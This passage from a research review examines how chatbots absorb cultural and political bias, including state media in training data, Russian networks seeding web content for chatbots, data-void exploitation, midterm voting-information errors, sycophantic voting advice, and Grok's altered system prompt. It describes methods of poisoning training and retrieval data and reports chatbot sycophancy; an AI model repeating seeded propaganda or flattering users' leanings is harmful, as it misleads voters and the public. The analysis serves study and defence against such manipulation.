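A second program predicted each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for unaided texts to 83.5% for texts written with the tool. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Emails about leave contain few references to national foods or festivals, so the researchers concluded that the tool had changed style as well as subject matter. But the suggestions for the emails were mostly stock phrases, such as "finds you well". If both groups accepted them, their emails would become harder to tell apart without becoming more Western.

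The essays show the loss of detail more directly. One unaided essay about the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with the tool mentioned family gatherings, "joyous celebrations" and warmth. Unaided essays on biryani named regional versions and side dishes, but those written with the tool often called the dish "rich" and "flavorful".

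The texts that 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided formed 2,784 pairs. The researchers' test treated each pair as independent even though the same texts appeared in many pairs, which makes the results seem more precise than they are. The main evidence for the direction of the change is the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 SD, which is small.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) raises another objection to this kind of similarity score, that it is sensitive to text length. This probably matters less here, because the essays in all four groups were of similar length.

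The experiment cannot show whether people's preferences changed. Three Indians who used the tool wrote about sushi, and none did so without it. With the tool, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% without it. Almost the same share wrote about Christmas with the tool as without it. With so few people, chance could explain all of these differences.

### Work emails and ideas for local problems

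Later research suggests that AI can also pull writing away from Western habits. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote unaided in one task and could edit an AI draft in the other two. The draft was either direct, or indirect with many apologies and polite phrases.

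Direct drafts reduced the number of indirect and polite expressions in Japanese participants' emails by 3.7 per 100 words, and indirect drafts raised the number in Americans' emails by 4.9. Drafts in a participant's usual style changed the number by about 0.5 or less.

This pattern was almost inevitable because, on average, at least 85% of the words in participants' final emails came from the draft, so a draft unlike a person's usual writing would produce a larger change. Sakai and colleagues had also picked the drafts with the strongest contrast. They analysed only people who asked for a draft both times, which 64% of American and 97% of Japanese participants did.

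A cultural mismatch can also make a chatbot less useful. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, people produced more useful ideas for local problems, though not more original ones, when the model came from their own culture. The match did not make their ideas for global problems more useful.

Telling people about a model's values may make them more cautious. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), writers relied less on an AI's suggestions after seeing an overview of the values it supposedly held, based on 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Most of the suggestions were neutral on those values, so the writers were probably reacting to the description rather than to bias in the text.

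### From values in a conversation to public opinion

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured how a conversation with a chatbot affects people's values. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written restatement of the considerations.

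After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various goals, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted the score for social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from the score for personal values, such as achievement and independence. Compared with the people who read the text, those who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) towards personal values. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

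The direction of the shift matches the individualist tilt in Jeripity Venkata's audit, and no one had told the chatbots to persuade. But the study does not show that a tilt in the answers caused the shift, because it compared the chatbots with a fixed text, not with a chatbot that stressed family duties. It also tested only Americans and measured general values, not views on public issues. A change that fades within one short session is unlikely to alter a society's values unless repeated use makes it last.

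In experiments with biased autocomplete, writing with a slanted tool shifted people's attitudes, which makes it more plausible that cultural bias in models affects public opinion. But those tools suggested text favoring one side of a specific question, whereas a cultural lean usually appears in the examples or advice a model gives. A direct test would randomly assign people in a country such as India to use an ordinary model or a locally adapted one for several months, then survey their views on questions such as divorce or respect for authority.

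## State media in training data

A government that controls its country's press also influences language models, because they learn from text on the web. American chatbots answer questions about the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and news scripted by the Chinese state is probably part of the reason. Researchers have found a similar pattern in the languages of other countries with little press freedom. Russian organisations seem to have published text meant for chatbots rather than human readers. Tests of whether this works have had mixed results, and most concern web search rather than training.

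The main evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May. Companies keep their training data secret, so no single experiment could show that state media had changed a commercial model. The paper instead combines six studies, each filling a gap left by the others.

### State wording in an open training corpus

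In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, in an open training corpus. The corpus, CulturaX, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

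To detect copying, they counted the five-word sequences that two documents share. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, the score is

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in first document × sequences in second document)

The threshold for a match was a score of 0.2. For example, if two documents have 100 and 400 sequences and share 40, they score 40 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.2. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and each judged that at least 85% of those pairs involved copying.

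About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated media. The share was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that named political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in training data than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts pages anywhere on the web that share wording with state text, but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

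Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. Most of the others shared only some passages with a state article, because official wording spreads across the Chinese internet. A page that quotes a state article to criticise it would also count as a match, so the 3.1 million documents are not all favourable to the government. Companies might filter such pages out before training.

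### Completing phrases from memory

The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on this text. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and asked them to continue. They counted a phrase as memorized if less than 40% of the characters in the model's version had to be changed to match the real ending. The models had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the corpus.

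The models that Waight and colleagues tested had very probably been trained on state text. They reproduced some passages that the researchers had picked at random from widely reprinted scripted articles. Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so a model might complete a state phrase that was not in its training data, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the common web phrases. Even if a model has memorized a slogan, its answers may still dispute it.

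### Training a small model on scripted news

The third study tested whether training on state text changes a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions of it, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles scripted by the government
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
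- web text that shared little or no wording with state-coordinated media.

Every version then had the same brief post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had skipped the extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The table shows shortened versions of some answers given after training on 64,000 examples.

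| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Other web text | Yes | Yes |

This design addresses an alternative explanation, that people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so Chinese text in general has some effect. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, although both came from Chinese newspapers and covered similar subjects in the same years. Differences between Chinese and English writers can't explain that larger effect, which is probably due to the government's scripts.

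The comparison may understate the state's influence, because the state also controls the unscripted articles. But the researchers matched topics only by broad categories such as business or local politics, so the two sets of articles may still have differed in subject.

The experiment shows that state text can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a commercial model. Text that comes late in training influences a model more, and here the state text came last. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions.

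The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and it was smaller in English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress represents the people. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on its subject. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

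Translation could distort such a comparison, for example by making criticism sound milder. The researchers translated every answer into the other language and showed each pair either entirely in Chinese or entirely in English, so the assistants could not tell which answer came from which question. The translated answer was sometimes the originally Chinese one and sometimes the originally English one. Answers about other countries went through the same process and showed no overall tilt, so translation is unlikely to explain the result for China.

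The researchers then had models judge the answers of four commercial models. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Models therefore don't just write more politely about every government in Chinese.

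These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100%.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese.

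Judging from the study's sample, only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, so a slanted answer could reach people who never used the chatbot. The study did not test whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

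In the sixth study, researchers looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden. This rule excludes languages like Spanish, in which no single government controls most of the press. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the national language. They then compared the results with each country's score in the World Press Freedom Index.

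The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two languages were about even, or the answers in the national language were somewhat more critical. The pattern held with other measures of press freedom, and in nearly every case when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so speakers' general attitude to governments is unlikely to be the cause.

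This is only a correlation among 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth and in how much text their people publish online. A government could be more popular with its own citizens than with people who write about it in English. Where critics risk punishment, researchers can't tell from published text how much of the praise is sincere.

### The part played by post-training

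Post-training is harder to rule out than translation as an explanation for the language gap. Companies may do more post-training in English. If it teaches a model to mention criticism of governments, the model's English answers could become more critical while its Chinese answers stay closer to what it learned in pretraining. The gap would then depend on both stages.

The experiment with Llama offers some support for this idea. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Better post-training in a language might reduce the influence of state media, but it might also hide that influence. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap between languages by automatically translating every question into English. Users would then get the same answer in every language, whatever text had shaped it.

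### Newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it was published, so the researchers repeated several of its studies on newer models. *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion site, reports that all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries.

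The new tests exclude refusals, whereas the original studies judged them like any other answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's results are therefore based on fewer questions and probably leave out some of the most sensitive ones.

Messing also reports that newer models complete far more state phrases from memory. Part of the increase may come from the method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers instructed only the newer models to continue the text without comment. They also now look for a phrase's ending anywhere in a model's reply instead of only at the start, but they applied this looser rule to old and new models alike.

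Comparing a model's answers between languages can miss a bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable, and described China's system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* compared models within each language and found that DeepSeek was the most favourable to China in both. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found a similarly small gap between languages when it tested five Chinese-made models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models gave wrong or evasive answers 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. China also regulates what its models may say, so these results can't be attributed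 to training data alone.

### Text published for chatbots to find

The researchers have no evidence that governments meant to influence models with the state media they studied. Other organisations seem to have tried. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Critics call publishing material to influence models "LLM grooming".

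A month later, NewsGuard reported a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to training data, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web. This problem is easier to fix than one in training data, since a company can block a website from its chatbot's searches.

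Later tests also found chatbots using Russian propaganda. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU and US sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers treated the group's claims as true or as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked false claims in some way. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, not the public version of ChatGPT.

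The failure rate was much higher in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. GDI, which monitors disinformation, had chosen topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search returns few other pages. A propagandist can create such a gap by inventing a story, because at first nobody else has written about it.

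A much larger test suggests that ordinary users seldom encounter this problem. Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier studies asked too few questions of too few models. They built a system to audit chatbots at scale and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than those studies suggested. This held for questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and even more so for general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

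These results are compatible if propaganda mainly affects answers on obscure subjects. A false story that only a few sites have covered may dominate a chatbot's answer about it, but few people will ask. The tests that started from known false stories therefore measure how vulnerable chatbots are to propaganda, but are weak evidence of how often users encounter it.

The language of a question also affects which sources AI systems cite when they search the web. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Chatbots and Google's AI summaries cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, though an answer can cite a source without endorsing it. The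 share did not rise before the election, so the difference probably comes mainly from how the systems search in each language rather than from a campaign to influence the vote.

A chatbot's own errors can also easily be mistaken for successful seeding. In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock singers criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months later, journalists asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him, and 11 of 24 answers were yes (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). But Claude named Serj Tankian, who was not one of the two singers in the videos. The journalists found no such criticism by Tankian, so Claude may have made up the claim.

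Russia may not be the only government interested in the method. Antipov (2026) reported in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* that Israel was paying for material designed for AI systems to index and cite. The claim rests on a single report in a Russian trade publication, which does not indicate whether the material has affected any answers.

### Has propaganda reached the models themselves?

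*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in training data rather than in search results. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They could still matter for subjects on which there is little other text.

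DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the first sentence of known articles to see whether it could continue them. It reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release about a documentary from a Chinese state broadcaster.

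The model did not reproduce other propaganda. It could not continue articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were empty in the archive because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Whether propaganda reached the model thus depended partly on technical accidents and on how Meta filtered its training data.

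Nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network changed what a model learned in training. DFRLab could not test this, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Even a model that could reproduce the articles word for word would not necessarily treat their claims as true or repeat them to users.

DFRLab recommends that developers filter propaganda out of archives like Common Crawl before training. That should work fairly well against a known network of websites. It would work much less well against Chinese state-coordinated media, since seven out of eight matching documents in CulturaX came from sites not on the researchers' lists of government and news sites.

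## Chatbots as sources of voting information in the 2026 US midterms

Publishing text to influence chatbots' answers about politics matters only if people ask chatbots about politics. On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state officials. About a fifth of adults had used AI to learn about the candidates or issues, or planned to. Chatbots often left out details about how to vote, and some of their answers were wrong. Campaigns also used chatbots to text voters and tried to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. Nobody has measured whether any of this changed an election result.

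### How many voters asked

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to register and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Pew's figure for October was much lower, at 8% of adults, but Pew asked only about current use.

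Undecided voters seem to have been less interested than others in using chatbots to learn about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,892 people in which 15% said they were likely to do so, compared with 9% of undecided voters. Far more people expected to use news articles (68%) or candidates' websites (57%).

Anthropic's data on its chatbot, Claude, seem to show much less interest. The company examined 250,000 conversations from late September and found that about 0.51% were about elections or voting, a figure also reported in EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of the conversations, or roughly 25.

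The two sets of figures are compatible because the poll counts people and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 40 conversations with a chatbot, and 200 of those people ask about the election in one conversation each. Then 20% of the people have asked about the election, but 0.5% of the conversations (200 ÷ 40,000) are about it. The poll also covers all chatbots and includes people who had not yet asked anything.

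This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the figures on recommendations. If 100 of the 1,000 people had asked once for help choosing a candidate, such requests would make up 0.25% of conversations, 25 times the share Anthropic found. Many of the 10% in the poll were probably still planning to ask. Others may have meant they would use AI to compare candidates and then decide for themselves, which Anthropic would not count as a request for a recommendation.

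Use of chatbots for voting information rose sharply at election time. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's usage data, found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's website and apps concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A count taken weeks before an election therefore greatly understates how much people use chatbots when they vote.

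### Errors about how to vote

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the public website. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

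In a larger test in June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. They compared the answers with official sources and reported the results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%.

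Every model gave Spanish speakers worse answers. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, mainly because more of them omitted deadlines, exceptions or acceptable forms of identification. When a model cited no sources, which probably means it had not searched the web, about a third of its answers were complete, and fewer than a tenth of its Spanish answers were.

Some of the errors could cost a person their vote:

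- Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.
- Five of the six models gave an old deadline for Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the official record. The models allowed five business days after the election, until 10 November, but the law allowed five calendar days, until 8 November.
- Models gave Ohio voters who had moved and missed the deadline for changing their address wrong instructions about which polling place to use.

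Other errors would do less damage. All six models wrongly stated, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter left the date off the envelope or wrote the wrong one. A court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. Someone who believes the chatbot will probably take more care with the date, although a voter who has already mailed an undated ballot might worry that it won't count.

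The wording of a question also affected how complete the answers were. In Utah, voters must write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check, compared with only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail. A voter who doesn't already know about a rule is therefore less likely to get a full explanation of it.

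These results probably overstate the problem nationwide, because the researchers chose several states because their rules had recently changed. They asked each question only once, and they tested every model except Muse Spark through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. But GPT-5.5 did best and was tested through the same kind of interface as Claude, so the interface alone is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

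### Why the error rates differ so much

Some published figures are far higher. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by an expert who works with the evaluation company Forum AI, reports that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. Results differ between the tests in the table mostly because the researchers counted different things as failures.

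| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 45% |
| Forum AI | Factual error, clear partisan lean or citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet | 90% |

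The two tests that counted only wrong or outdated answers about voting procedures had similar results, despite using different chatbots and questions. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that mid-2026 chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in eight questions about voting procedures. Forum AI's figure also covers political news, so it doesn't measure how likely a chatbot is to send someone to the wrong polling place.

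Companies tried to reduce these errors by giving chatbots better sources. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October ChatGPT was using data on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects it with election officials. Anthropic showed Claude's users a banner directing them to a service from the same non-profit, and planned to add state voting data in October.

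More frequent web searches may not be enough to make chatbots' answers accurate. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of test questions about the midterms. In the June test, the same model gave accurate and complete answers only 64% of the time. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Outdated search results may also contribute, since official websites often keep pages about past elections online.

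Users can check an answer more easily if it names an official source. States United, a non-profit that works on election integrity, found in its study *AI and Elections* that ChatGPT named a state election website in 39.4% of answers and Google's AI in 55.6%. Such results go out of date quickly. For example, CyberScoop reported that between the study's two rounds, Google's AI stopped writing answers to election questions in private browsing mode and gave only links.

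### False claims about elections

A wrong deadline can stop someone from voting without changing their opinion, but a false claim about fraud can make people doubt the result. In the same June test, the researchers also asked the models leading questions based on false or misleading claims about topics such as voting machines and non-citizens voting. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and supported it in 1% and 2%, respectively.

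The six models did worst on claims that journalists had not thoroughly checked. Five of them failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Chatbots have had similar trouble with obscure Russian propaganda. Each test consisted of a single question, so the tests can't show whether a model would give in to a user who kept insisting.

### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

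In a March survey of 1,000 adults, 63% said they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to decide which candidate to vote for (Verasight, *Views on AI in elections*, 2026). Only about 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice, according to the analysis of usage data from earlier in the year.

Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Many voters know little about these contests, so a slanted answer could have the most effect there, as the experiment on the Massachusetts ballot measure suggests.

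Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat faced with 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Adam Johnson, who usually votes Republican in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose but said it should not tell him how to vote (Tech Times UK, *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice*, 2026).

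Johnson still found ChatGPT "a people pleaser" that spoke positively about whatever he leaned towards, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University warned that a chatbot might select information that supports what a voter already thinks, leaving the voter more confident without having learned more. People who had used AI to research their choices told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they voted with more confidence, but that could equally be because they had learned something.

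Companies' tests of neutrality may miss sycophancy. Anthropic checks whether Claude responds with equal depth and care to prompts from across the political spectrum, and reports scores of 95% and 96% for two models. A chatbot that agreed warmly with both conservatives and liberals might also score well. To detect sycophancy, researchers would have to ask about the same candidates while changing only the user's stated views, and check whether the facts in the answer changed.

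If chatbots mostly agree with their users, they will persuade few voters to switch sides. In the candidate experiments, people who talked to a chatbot that argued for their own candidate hardly changed their preference, though they became slightly more likely to say they would vote.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority found a different problem shortly before the October 2025 parliamentary election. It compared four chatbots with the online voting aids many Dutch people use, which match users' answers about a list of policies to the parties' positions. It gave the chatbots the views of invented voters, each matching a particular party.

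In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the voter's views. One chatbot did so over 80% of the time. The chatbots hardly ever recommended some smaller parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties exactly. The authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

These chatbots adapted too little to the user, which is the opposite of sycophancy. The two parties had won the most seats in the previous election, so the models may have favoured the parties most covered in their training data, though the test could not establish this. This kind of error can move votes from small parties to large ones, because people with roughly similar views all get the same advice.

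The result doesn't apply directly to most American general elections, where voters choose between two main candidates whose parties they know. The closest equivalents are crowded primaries such as California's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a warning that current tools probably favour candidates more prominent in local news and on social media, because their views are easier to find. No American test comparable to the Dutch one has measured this advantage.

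### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Campaigns also used chatbots to start conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging voters. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, which campaigns use to record what people care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

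Few voters reply to such messages, judging by the one campaign whose figures Tadepalli reported. No campaign has published a comparison between voters it texted and a randomly chosen group it did not text, so the effect on votes is unknown. Even if such a trial found that the texts won votes, it would still be unclear whether the voters who replied were already supporters.

AI companies have different rules on campaign content. OpenAI prohibits using its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and does not run political advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic forbids deceptive campaigns but treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its tests, so a campaign that one company turns away can go to another.

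### Campaigns that try to change chatbots' answers

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that strategists had also begun writing for chatbots, publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are thought to use more readily, such as bullet points. Unlike the Pravda network, a campaign can do this openly on its own website.

Orchestra, a public relations firm that works with Democrats, commissioned a study of how campaigns could adapt to chatbots, using Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign in Georgia as its example. Evertune, the AI marketing company that did the research, estimated that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics a week (NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*). That is only about one for every 400 American adults. Both companies could gain business if campaigns worry about chatbots.

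Campaigns probably have little influence over chatbots' answers about voting procedures. In the June test, 60% of the sources that models cited on these questions were government sites and about 25% were civic non-profits, and no model tended to cite partisan sources. Campaigns have more scope to influence answers about a candidate's record, especially in local races, where the candidate's own website may be one of the few sources. Rewriting that website might change the answers voters receive, but there is no public evidence on whether those answers change votes.

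### The effect on the result

No study has yet measured whether chatbots changed the outcome of any race in 2026, and the available figures can only help bound the possible effect. If the 12% of adults who had used AI to find out how to vote, or planned to, each asked one question, and 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, about 1.7% of adults would have received a bad answer. Many of those errors would be harmless, and some people would check elsewhere. Lost votes would change a result only if they came mostly from one side. In a September survey by a political consultants' foundation, Democrats and Republicans reported using chatbots for election information at similar rates, but the weaker answers in Spanish could affect some groups more.

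An effect on people's choices would be harder to detect. An experiment would need about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a 1-percentage-point shift in a close race. If only a fifth of the treatment group used the chatbot, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.2 points, and each group would need nearly a million people. Researchers would also have to rely on how people say they voted, because the ballot is secret.

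Turnout is easier to study because American states record who voted. A company could show accurate voting information to a random half of the users who ask for it and, with users' consent, check the records to see whether that half voted at a higher rate than the other. Unlike Velez and colleagues, the company would not have to recruit people to use its chatbot.

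## Grok, and government rules on the political content of models

On 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white minority, into unrelated conversations on X. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Someone had changed its system prompt. Governments have since taken more interest in the political content of models. The United States now sets conditions on the models its agencies buy, and China already required public chatbots to uphold official values. Enforcing a neutrality rule requires a way to measure neutrality, and researchers don't agree on one.

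### What the changed prompt did

A change to the system prompt affects every conversation at once, without retraining. An instruction that isn't limited to relevant conversations can affect replies on any topic, which probably explains the baseball reply. Velez and colleagues avoided this by telling their chatbot to wait for a natural opening.

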